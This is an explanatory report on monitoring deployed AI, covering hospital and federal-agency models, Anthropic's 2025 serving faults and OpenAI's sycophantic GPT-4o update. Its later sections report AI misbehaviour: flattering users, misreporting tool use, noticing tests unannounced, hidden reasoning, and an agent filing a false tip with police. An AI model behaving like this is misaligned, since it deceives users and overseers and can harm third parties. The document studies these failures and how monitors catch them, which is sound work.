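In 2023, about 65% of hospitals surveyed by the American Hospital Association used predictive models connected to their health records, and 61% of those users had evaluated the models on their own data, according to MedTech Dive. About a quarter of all the surveyed hospitals therefore used models without reporting such an evaluation.

The share of hospitals using predictive AI has kept growing and reached 71% in 2024, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a brief from ASTP, the federal office for health technology. Healthcare Dive reports from the same data that 86% of hospitals in larger health systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. *Predictive AI adoption climbs as hospitals tighten governance* reports that medium and large hospitals, urban hospitals, members of health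 systems and customers of the leading health-record supplier were more likely to check accuracy and bias locally. Critical-access hospitals, a federal category of small and mostly rural hospitals, were less likely to.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed responses from 2,203 hospitals to the 2025 survey in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They found that 70% of the hospitals used AI to predict risks for inpatients. Of those that used predictive AI, 74% had models from their record supplier and 55% had models of their own, though the researchers suspect that most of the hospitals' own models were adapted from commercial products. Hospitals in larger systems were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to have developed predictive models themselves, after allowing for size, finances and other differences. They probably also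 have more people who can test a model.

Hospitals reported these practices themselves, and a single test before release could count as an evaluation. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asks separately about monitoring after release, but a yes could mean anything from a yearly meeting to a daily count of alerts.

Saint Louis University Hospital does a modest version of this monitoring. Its staff count how often the sepsis alert goes off in each part of the hospital, and how many alerts get a response within 30 minutes. A doctor on the hospital's sepsis committee told CAP Today that the response rate was probably 50% to 60%. Neither measure requires anyone to decide who really had sepsis. The alert counts would reveal a surge like the one in 2020, or a ward where a broken data feed had stopped the alerts, and the response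 rate would reveal alert fatigue. The committee is also collecting results to compare with the performance it had expected at its chosen threshold.

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes an audit of a Stanford model that identifies hospital patients who may need to discuss their wishes for future care. The auditors used clinicians' judgements as the correct answers and could match them to the model's predictions for 225 patients. The clinicians agreed with 80% of the model's 85 flags. For Hispanic or Latino patients whose race the records listed as "Other", they agreed with the model in only 29% of cases. This method avoids the problem of prevented outcomes, because treatment that follows an alert can't change a judgement that a clinician has already given. However, it tests only whether the model agrees with clinicians.

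Even at Stanford, many patient groups were too small to draw conclusions about. A rural hospital would have the same problem with all its patients combined. If it had 1,000 stays a year and the 3.3% sepsis rate of the four systems in the 2026 study, it would see only about 33 sepsis cases a year.

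## US federal agencies: the duty to monitor and the means to do it

US federal agencies have less choice about how closely to monitor their AI than hospitals had with the sepsis model. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, requires them to monitor any AI that strongly affects people's rights or safety, and to stop using it if they don't. Auditors have since found agencies that couldn't show how well their systems worked, and one that couldn't tell which of its documents an AI system had written.

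### What the budget office requires

The rules are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025). It replaced a March 2024 memorandum with many of the same practices. It doesn't apply to national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its risk rules.

AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses qualify, including diagnosing patients, deciding who keeps a benefit, detecting fraud against government services and screening job applicants. A system can be high-impact even if a person approves every decision. An official may conclude that a listed use isn't high-impact, for example because staff give the output little weight, but must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

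For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before release, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. It must also offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback from users and the public.

Monitoring means testing and periodic human review "where feasible". It has to be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data or the setting in which people use it. These include most of the causes an engineer would consider after an alarm. But OMB doesn't specify how often to test, what to measure or how large a decline is acceptable. An agency could plausibly claim to comply by reviewing 50 decisions a year. If the error rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the reviewers would find about ten errors instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

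Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they followed these practices. OMB requires agencies to safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply. Pilots of limited size and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

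### Compliance in 2026

Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Most were pilots or at an earlier stage. Agencies differed widely in how many uses they called high-impact.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done by the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems in use, and had withdrawn four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor listed one high-impact use and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. NASA also listed one and told reporters that the proper safeguards were in place, but its inventory showed that staff were still developing the monitoring and had not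 completed an independent review.

The Departments of Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice and Transportation neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. Health and Human Services had reported more uses of AI than any other agency. The five departments may have followed the practices without publishing anything, but outsiders could not check.

Waivers were rare, perhaps because an agency can avoid all seven practices by deciding that a use isn't high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records-management system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more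 AI use*, 2026), although OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening. Any of these judgements could be correct, because the test is how much a decision depends on the AI's output, but each agency judges its own uses and has less work to do if it finds they aren't high-impact.

Staffing was still a problem in the autumn, when an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

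### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs its own hospitals and clinics. It gives staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patient information: VA GPT, which the department created, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A doctor enters clinical information and a prompt, and can copy the answer into the patient's record. The department's inspector general, an independent watchdog, warned in its *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026) that VA's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of these tools.

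VA OIG published its full findings in June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). VA could not measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work. The inspectors found 135 prompts that employees had shared with each other, of which 79 were clinical, mostly for writing notes. VA did not centrally evaluate the prompts or the answers they produced. It also could not identify which patient records staff had used a chat tool to write.

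The inspectors looked for any mention of AI in VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. They found none. This is weak evidence that the tools were safe, because the form had no category for AI and staff may classify a report by what happened to the patient. If a chat tool left an allergy out of a summary and the patient then received the wrong drug, the report would probably describe a medication error. VA's patient-safety centre had asked in 2025 to add AI to the list of causes, but VA shares the reporting system with the Defense Department, and the request had not led to a formal decision.

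VA's tools are likely to make some errors. The inspectors cite a study that found a hallucination rate of 1.5% in AI-written clinical notes, counting false statements presented as fact as hallucinations. The study rated 44% of these as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Those figures come from a different system, so they don't show how often VA's tools make mistakes.

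Without a record of where each note came from, VA would struggle to investigate even a mistake that somebody noticed. Suppose a nurse finds that a summary has left out a patient's blood thinner. An investigator would need a record of the tool, its version and the prompt to find other summaries made the same way and check them for the same omission.

VA already applied stricter rules to a similar product, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. It was piloting that tool and classed it as high-impact, with testing, monitoring and human oversight. It had not classed the chat tools as high-impact, although most of the shared clinical prompts did much the same job. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a medical record, rather than finding existing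 pages.

One leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to minimise bureaucratic oversight and push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level. That is a fair reading of part of M-25-21, in which OMB tells agencies to remove unnecessary requirements as well as control risks. The department's AI teams were also small, and the institute that helped run the health service's AI work had three staff.

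The inspectors had used Copilot Chat themselves to review interview transcripts and documents. They checked its output against the originals and explained that this use wasn't high-impact because they didn't base decisions on it. The same product can evidently be high-impact in a clinic but not in an auditor's office, so an agency that classifies each product as a whole will misclassify some uses.

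The VA's health service agreed with two of the three recommendations and accepted the other "in principle". It promised rules for clinical use by April 2027, covering tests before release, ongoing monitoring and penalties for misuse. It gave patient-safety staff a place on a committee that assesses AI, and planned to add an AI category to the error reports. The category will make incidents easier to count, but only when the person filing the report knows that a chat tool was involved. The plan also includes "transparency mechanisms" but does not specify whether these will label AI-written notes.

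### Audit results at the tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had more of the necessary records than VA, but made less use of them than it could have. It uses several models to help decide which tax returns to audit and what to examine in them. One model recommends three items on an individual's return for an auditor to examine. It learns from how the lines of a return normally relate to each other, but not from the results of past audits.

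*The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the IRS had evaluated its models before release, using pilots and old audit results, but had no sufficient process for checking afterwards whether they worked better than the methods they replaced. The IRS therefore couldn't show whether the models were improving its audits, though the inspectors did not find that the models had got worse.

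Monitoring is difficult partly because the correct answers come late. For 2021 tax returns, the first audits started in October 2022 and the model last ran in February 2023, when most of the audits were unfinished. Audits in the division for large businesses took more than a year on average. But audit results that arrive too late to improve one year's model can still improve the next year's.

TIGTA suggested comparing the model's recommendations with what auditors found. For example, suppose auditors examine 500 home-office deductions that the model recommended and change the tax in 25 cases. They also examine 300 rental losses that the model didn't recommend and change the tax in 150. The model is then raising false alarms about home offices and missing a problem with rental losses. The IRS could find both problems without a drift detector, because auditors already record their adjustments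 when they close a case.

This comparison covers only returns that somebody chose to audit. The IRS also has a research programme whose audits are statistically representative of taxpayers in general. Those audits could serve the same purpose as the suspicious payments that Stripe lets through at random, since they would reveal errors in returns that the model classifies as normal. An older IRS scoring method already depends on the programme.

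The IRS also has to decide what counts as good performance. A pilot of a model for selecting individual returns to audit suggested that audits would bring in more tax per hour, but that more of them would end without changing the taxpayer's bill. The IRS had not decided whether to use the model.

The IRS agreed to monitor its models, subject to staffing and to new guidance from the Treasury, but neither condition had improved much a year later. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, found in March that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support or develop AI tools. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* reported that, as of July, the IRS office that oversees the agency's AI inventory had still not received Treasury guidance on carrying out OMB's rules.

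TIGTA then examined five high-impact uses that help the IRS select work. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments made under older rules. Four of the five had no records of how staff had tested the data. Staff said they had done the checks, and FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that managers had not prioritised documenting or standardising them. In September 2026 the IRS promised to complete assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November, seven months after OMB's deadline. OMB's rules called for the agency to stop any high-impact use that lacked an assessment, unless it had waived the requirement.

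### What practitioners told the standards institute

In March 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the most detailed federal account of why monitoring is difficult, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). For the report, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report combines participants' comments with excerpts from 87 papers and sorts them into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table are for an imaginary agency that awards benefits.

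| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Errors in a sample of decisions that staff recheck |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Failed requests and response times |
| Human factors | Are the outputs clear and useful to people? | How often caseworkers overrule the model, and why |
| Security | Can somebody attack or misuse it? | Applications with hidden instructions for the model |
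| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether rejected applicants can appeal |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Whether eligible people stop applying |

Human factors made up a larger share of workshop participants' comments than of the papers, which discussed security more. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. These matter for VA's chat tools, for example, because the harm from an omission depends on whether a busy doctor notices it.

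Participants complained that they lacked trusted methods, citing a shortage of standards and independently assessed tools. Some were unsure what to measure, and one said it was unclear what to do after a monitor found an anomaly. A standard method may also be hard to write, because a measure that is useful for one system can be useless for another. NIST's short summary, *New Report*, lists as open questions how often to monitor and whether the frequency should depend on the level of risk. M-25-21 had left these matters to agencies.

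Agencies and companies often don't know what an outside application does with their data, or which AI services their employees use on personal devices. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. The experiment is closer to diagnosis than to monitoring, and it suggests that a customer who sees only a model's answers may be unable to explain them.

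Suppliers release new features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them, and human reviewers may not keep up as the number of users grows. Competition and paperwork weaken the incentive to monitor, and organisations give low priority to sharing information that would mainly help others. Organisations also need money, computing power and trained staff to do the monitoring.

These are the views of experts who were already interested in monitoring. Rao and colleagues did not measure how often agencies fail to monitor their systems, or which barrier causes the most failures. They also concentrated on generative AI, so their findings apply more to VA's chat tools than to the IRS's models.

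### When a supplier runs the model

Diagnosis is harder when an agency buys its model, because the evidence is split between the agency and the supplier. For example, the model used by the agency with 300 applications a month might start to recommend rejecting 30% of them instead of 20%. The agency has the applications and its own final decisions, but the supplier may hold the model's version history and the logs of what the software received. Without those, the agency can't tell whether applicants have changed, a field has stopped arriving or the supplier has installed a new model.

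The supplier may not be able to explain the change either. Rao and colleagues cite one paper noting that developers don't know how a customer uses their model unless the customer tells them, and another warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. In March 2026 GAO asked OMB for guidance on handling privacy when agencies audit models that contain sensitive information, according to MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says*.

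Agencies themselves may not keep the evidence. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports on guidance that requires agencies to work out which AI-related materials to preserve. An agency that wants prompts and answers for later investigations therefore can't assume that federal records rules will ensure they are saved.

A contract can specify who keeps the logs and who may see them. In M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to retain sufficient rights to government data and to consider terms that prioritise performance monitoring. OMB also encourages agencies, "where practicable", to keep testing the AI they have bought under real conditions. The memorandum's list of recommendations doesn't mention access to the supplier's logs, notice of a new model version or the right to return to an old one. The White House (2025) announced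 a companion memorandum, M-25-22, on how agencies should buy AI.

*GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that OMB's later guidance on buying language models told agencies to collect documents that describe a product, such as system and data cards, but cautioned them against requiring sensitive technical details. Suppliers have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but a general description of a model won't explain why its answers changed on a particular day. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has found that agencies and vendors have trouble following AI guidance on top of the ordinary purchasing rules, especially when deciding at which stage to assess the risks.

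The supplier often controls changes as well. VA's inspectors noted that neither chat tool could search the web during their review, but that Copilot Chat could by the time they published their report. A wrong answer might come from out-of-date information in the model or, after the change, from a bad web page. An investigator would need to know the date of the change to tell whether a web page could be the cause.

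An agency can learn some things about a system without the supplier's help. OMB requires an agency that can't see the code, model or data to test a high-impact system before release in another way, such as by sending it cases and observing the answers. The benefits agency could send the same 100 old applications every month. If the answers stay the same while rejections of new applications rise, the cause is probably in the new applications or in the way the agency prepares them. If 12 answers change, the supplier has probably changed something. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the agency would first have to measure their normal variation. It would also have to keep the supplier from training on the test cases. OMB tells agencies to check for this risk.

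Such a test can suggest that the supplier caused the problem, but it can't identify what the supplier changed, and the agency can't repair the model. Michigan Medicine was in a similar position because it could not alter the sepsis model's weights.

Suppliers weren't the cause of every failure, though. VA created VA GPT itself and still couldn't trace its output. The IRS developed its models with contractors, but the audit results it needed were in its own files.

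If the supplier won't fix a fault, the agency may have to stop using the system, because OMB requires agencies to do so when they can't control the risks. Stopping can take more staff than monitoring did. When the IRS automated how it selects items on individual returns, it moved the 14 people who had done the work by hand to other jobs. If it switched the model off, it would need people to do that work again.

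## When answers from large language models got worse

An agency that buys a language model depends on its supplier to notice when the answers get worse. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released changes that made their models worse. Both companies have detailed logs, version histories and large engineering teams, but their tests missed the problems, and complaints from users helped to expose them.

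Part of the difficulty is that most answers have no simple score. A fraud model returns a number, and within weeks its operators can check it against whether the cardholder complained. When somebody asks a chatbot how to settle a quarrel with a friend, its operators never receive a correct answer to compare with the reply.

### Why the usual checks work less well

In *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* (2025), Murphy and Underwood explain why operators can't simply reuse the checks that work for ordinary software. (MLOps is the work of building, running and monitoring machine-learning systems.) Underwood leads reliability at Anthropic, and Murphy runs a start-up in the same field. They argue that the quality of the answers users receive is the only measure of reliability that matters.

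An operator of ordinary software sets a threshold on a measure such as response time and gets an alarm when the service crosses it. This works if the measure is normally stable, as with an insurance model that reads a few facts and should always answer within seconds. A language model might name a capital city at once but need minutes for a mathematical problem stated in just as few words, so a slow answer may mean a fault or only a hard question. Quality is even harder to monitor this way, because someone or something has to judge each answer. Murphy and Underwood expect that checking an answer as the model writes it would take about as much computing as writing it.

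Operators also replay fixed questions and compare the replies with expected ones. Murphy and Underwood give the example "How many legs do humans have?", with the expected reply "Two". A model might give the more thoughtful answer that most people have two, but some have one or none because of injury, illness or a condition they were born with. The test would report this better answer as a deviation. A team could rewrite the test to accept it, but no list could cover every acceptable summary of, say, a long contract.

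A canary release, which gives the new version to a small share of users first, doesn't need expected answers. But a model's behaviour depends on what people ask, which changes over time, so a team may have to watch for so long that it delays the release. Companies also often run several models at once, and these can influence each other, leaving no stable baseline for comparison. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) later gave some evidence of the first problem at OpenAI. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when the next model replaced it. OpenAI had also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain part of the variation.

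Murphy and Underwood conclude that the only signal known to work is what real users do, such as clicking, asking again or copying an answer. They dislike this conclusion because it leaves quality control to the customers. Microsoft's Brendan Burns said at a 2025 conference that the company checks new models for its Azure cloud service by having other language models judge the output and having its own employees click a thumbs-up button. Few organisations have enough employees to rate output this way. Murphy and Underwood think the approach can weed out outrageous answers but can't clearly separate good ones from mediocre ones.

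### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models. The faults degraded the models' answers in August and September of that year. Anthropic runs the models, which include Opus, Sonnet and Haiku in decreasing order of size, on three kinds of chip and offers them through its own service, Amazon's and Google's.

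| | Misrouted requests | Corrupted output | Lost words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | August 5 | August 25 | August 26 |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |
| Repair began | September 4 | September 2 | September 4 |

In the first fault, the software sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. The share of misdirected requests peaked two days later. It never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

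These shares understate how many people had trouble. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the fault had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even if the software had misrouted a constant 0.8% of messages, each independently, a user who sent 45 would have had a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. The actual routing was "sticky", so after one message went to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too. Some users got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual.

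The second fault came from a misconfigured setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to a word or symbol that didn't fit the context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was the hardest to find. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing at random among the most probable ones. If a sentence begins "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might have a probability of 97%. The faulty software could exclude the most probable token, so that Claude had to choose an unlikely one.

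An earlier repair had hidden this fault. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers discovered that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit calculations. When they fixed the mismatch in August 2025, they removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. This exposed a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the server was processing together and how engineers had configured the model.

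Whether the bug appeared also depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran just before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### Why Anthropic took weeks to find them

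Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its engineers had run benchmarks and safety tests, tried the models by hand and released changes to small groups first, but none of this had shown the decline that users described. Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may miss it.

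Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too much on noisy tests. As an invented example, suppose Claude normally gets 80% of benchmark questions right, but only 40% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall score falls from 80% to 79.7%. With 500 questions, the standard error can be as large as 1.8 percentage points, so nobody would notice the drop. Detecting it reliably could take more than 60,000 questions. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would have fallen to 73.6%. Sending 500 questions through the live system during that hour would probably have revealed the problem.

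The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints surged on August 29, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change, which had looked routine.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. An engineer might therefore know that answers had got worse but be unable to see the prompts needed to reproduce the fault.

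In a September 9 notice quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic described the problems as resolved, but it had not yet identified every affected model. The notice said the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later, the company added in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that the second issue in the notice had also affected Opus 3. Its engineers had found this through user reports.

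Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working software from broken, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live systems. It also promised tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep reporting bad answers. Its simplest change was to check for unexpected characters before releasing new software. This check resembles the schemas at Google, because a program can count Thai letters in answers to English questions without judging the quality of the answers. It would catch a repeat of the second fault but could easily miss the other two.

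### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that was too sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The fault was in what the model had learned, and every server was working as intended.

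OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, the new version did well in tests of mathematics, programming, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran safety checks, which dealt mostly with malicious users. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users while others kept the old one. The results suggested that people liked the new one.

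The A/B test was less independent of the model's training than it looked, because OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the kind of signal it had just used in training. A model that has learned to win approval by flattering people should get more approval in such a test. Testing more users would have made the result more precise without removing this bias.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try each new model by hand, had said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

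OpenAI also had a written rule against sycophancy, but its release process did not include a test for it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a whole section against sycophancy. Researchers at OpenAI were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the checks before a release.

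The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. There were soon widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI was watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

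OpenAI reacted within days, while Anthropic needed weeks, probably in large part because the faults were of different kinds. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its new tendency to flatter appeared across the whole service, and people could recognise it from one another's screenshots. Anthropic's faults were intermittent and looked different to different users. OpenAI could also return to the previous model without knowing which change had caused the flattery.

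Outsiders had less information. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences that might explain the flattery. But OpenAI attributes the flattery mostly to training, which outsiders can't inspect. Murphy and Underwood describe this as an everyday problem for customers. A model called "GPT-4o" may answer differently two hours later because the supplier has changed the model, the system prompt or a safety filter, and most customers have no easy way to find out which.

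OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even small updates. It had not announced this one, because it expected the effect to be subtle.

### Language models as graders

Both companies now use language models to judge far more answers than people could read. OpenAI replays old conversations, much as operators of ordinary software replay old requests, but its method doesn't need an expected answer. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The model awaiting release wrote the next reply, and a second model checked it for particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies to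 predict how often the new model would misbehave after release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed its predictions before looking at the live results. When the frequency of a type of forbidden content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. A typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the prediction might be 15 or about 7.

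Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a much simpler method, which was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rates changed a lot, though nobody knows before a release which rates those will be.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real tools, which engineers may be able to reduce. The simulation would still have revealed calculator hacking before people began using GPT-5.1, the first model to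 do it.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. The graders also make mistakes. A simulation in April 2025 might have shown the flattery in GPT-4o, but only if somebody had written a grader for it or the automated search for new misbehaviour had flagged it as a problem.

Replaying real conversations does help with another weakness of fixed tests, that models can often tell when they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of the examples in some traditional tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a later study in which models that reasoned a lot about who might be checking them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only when observed. Models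 that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though their absolute figures were inaccurate.

Anthropic grades live conversations as well. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a short instruction after each reply asks Claude to assess whether the conversation involved a harmful request. Claude records the type of harm, whether it refused, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and a one-sentence reason. This costs much less than Murphy and Underwood feared, because the model has just processed the conversation and adds only a few words. But the method checks for misuse, not whether answers are correct.

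With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger grader rated potentially harmful, 94% of the most urgent ones, and 1% of the rest. The stronger grader is itself a language model, so these figures measure agreement between two models, and harm that both fail to detect isn't counted as a miss. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, most flags can be wrong when harmful conversations are rare. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, the method would flag 780 of those and almost 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. The urgency score helps by letting reviewers start with the worst cases. Since June 2026, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

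### Summaries that hide individual conversations

Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, looks for patterns across many conversations without showing analysts the conversations themselves. Claude notes features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar conversations, and Claude writes a title and a summary for each group. Analysts see only the groups that are large enough to protect the people in them.

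Such summaries can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. If thousands of people asked Claude why it had switched to Thai, a new group of conversations might appear under a title describing the problem. Finding the cause would take much more information. To reproduce the lost-word fault, for example, an engineer would want the exact prompt, the type of chip and the number of requests the server was handling at the time. A summary written to protect privacy leaves out the prompt, and a fault that affects only a few people may never form a group large enough to show. Clio can therefore help detect faults, but it doesn't remove the obstacle that Anthropic's engineers met in 2025.

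### Reading a model's internal activity

Graders usually read a model's output, including any reasoning it writes down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's researchers fear this will become less effective because more capable models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

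The alternative is to monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes while answering. People can't read these directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations into text with two copies of the model. The first copy describes a set of activations in words, and the second has to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. The researchers train both together, so the first copy learns to include the information required for the reconstruction.

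Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which a grader that reads only the written text could have missed. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. A plausible description may still be wrong, because the training rewards accurately reconstructing the numbers and doesn't directly reward a description for being true or readable.

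Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use, based on tools that translate the models' internal activity into text. Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team has also moved away from trying to explain everything that happens inside a model, which proved difficult, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The monitors suit failures that involve a hidden belief or intention, but they would probably have helped little with the misrouted requests, where the cause was outside the model.

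### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Users can complain about a bad answer because they see it, but there may be nobody watching when a model acts as an agent and uses websites by itself. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the site's tip form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene.

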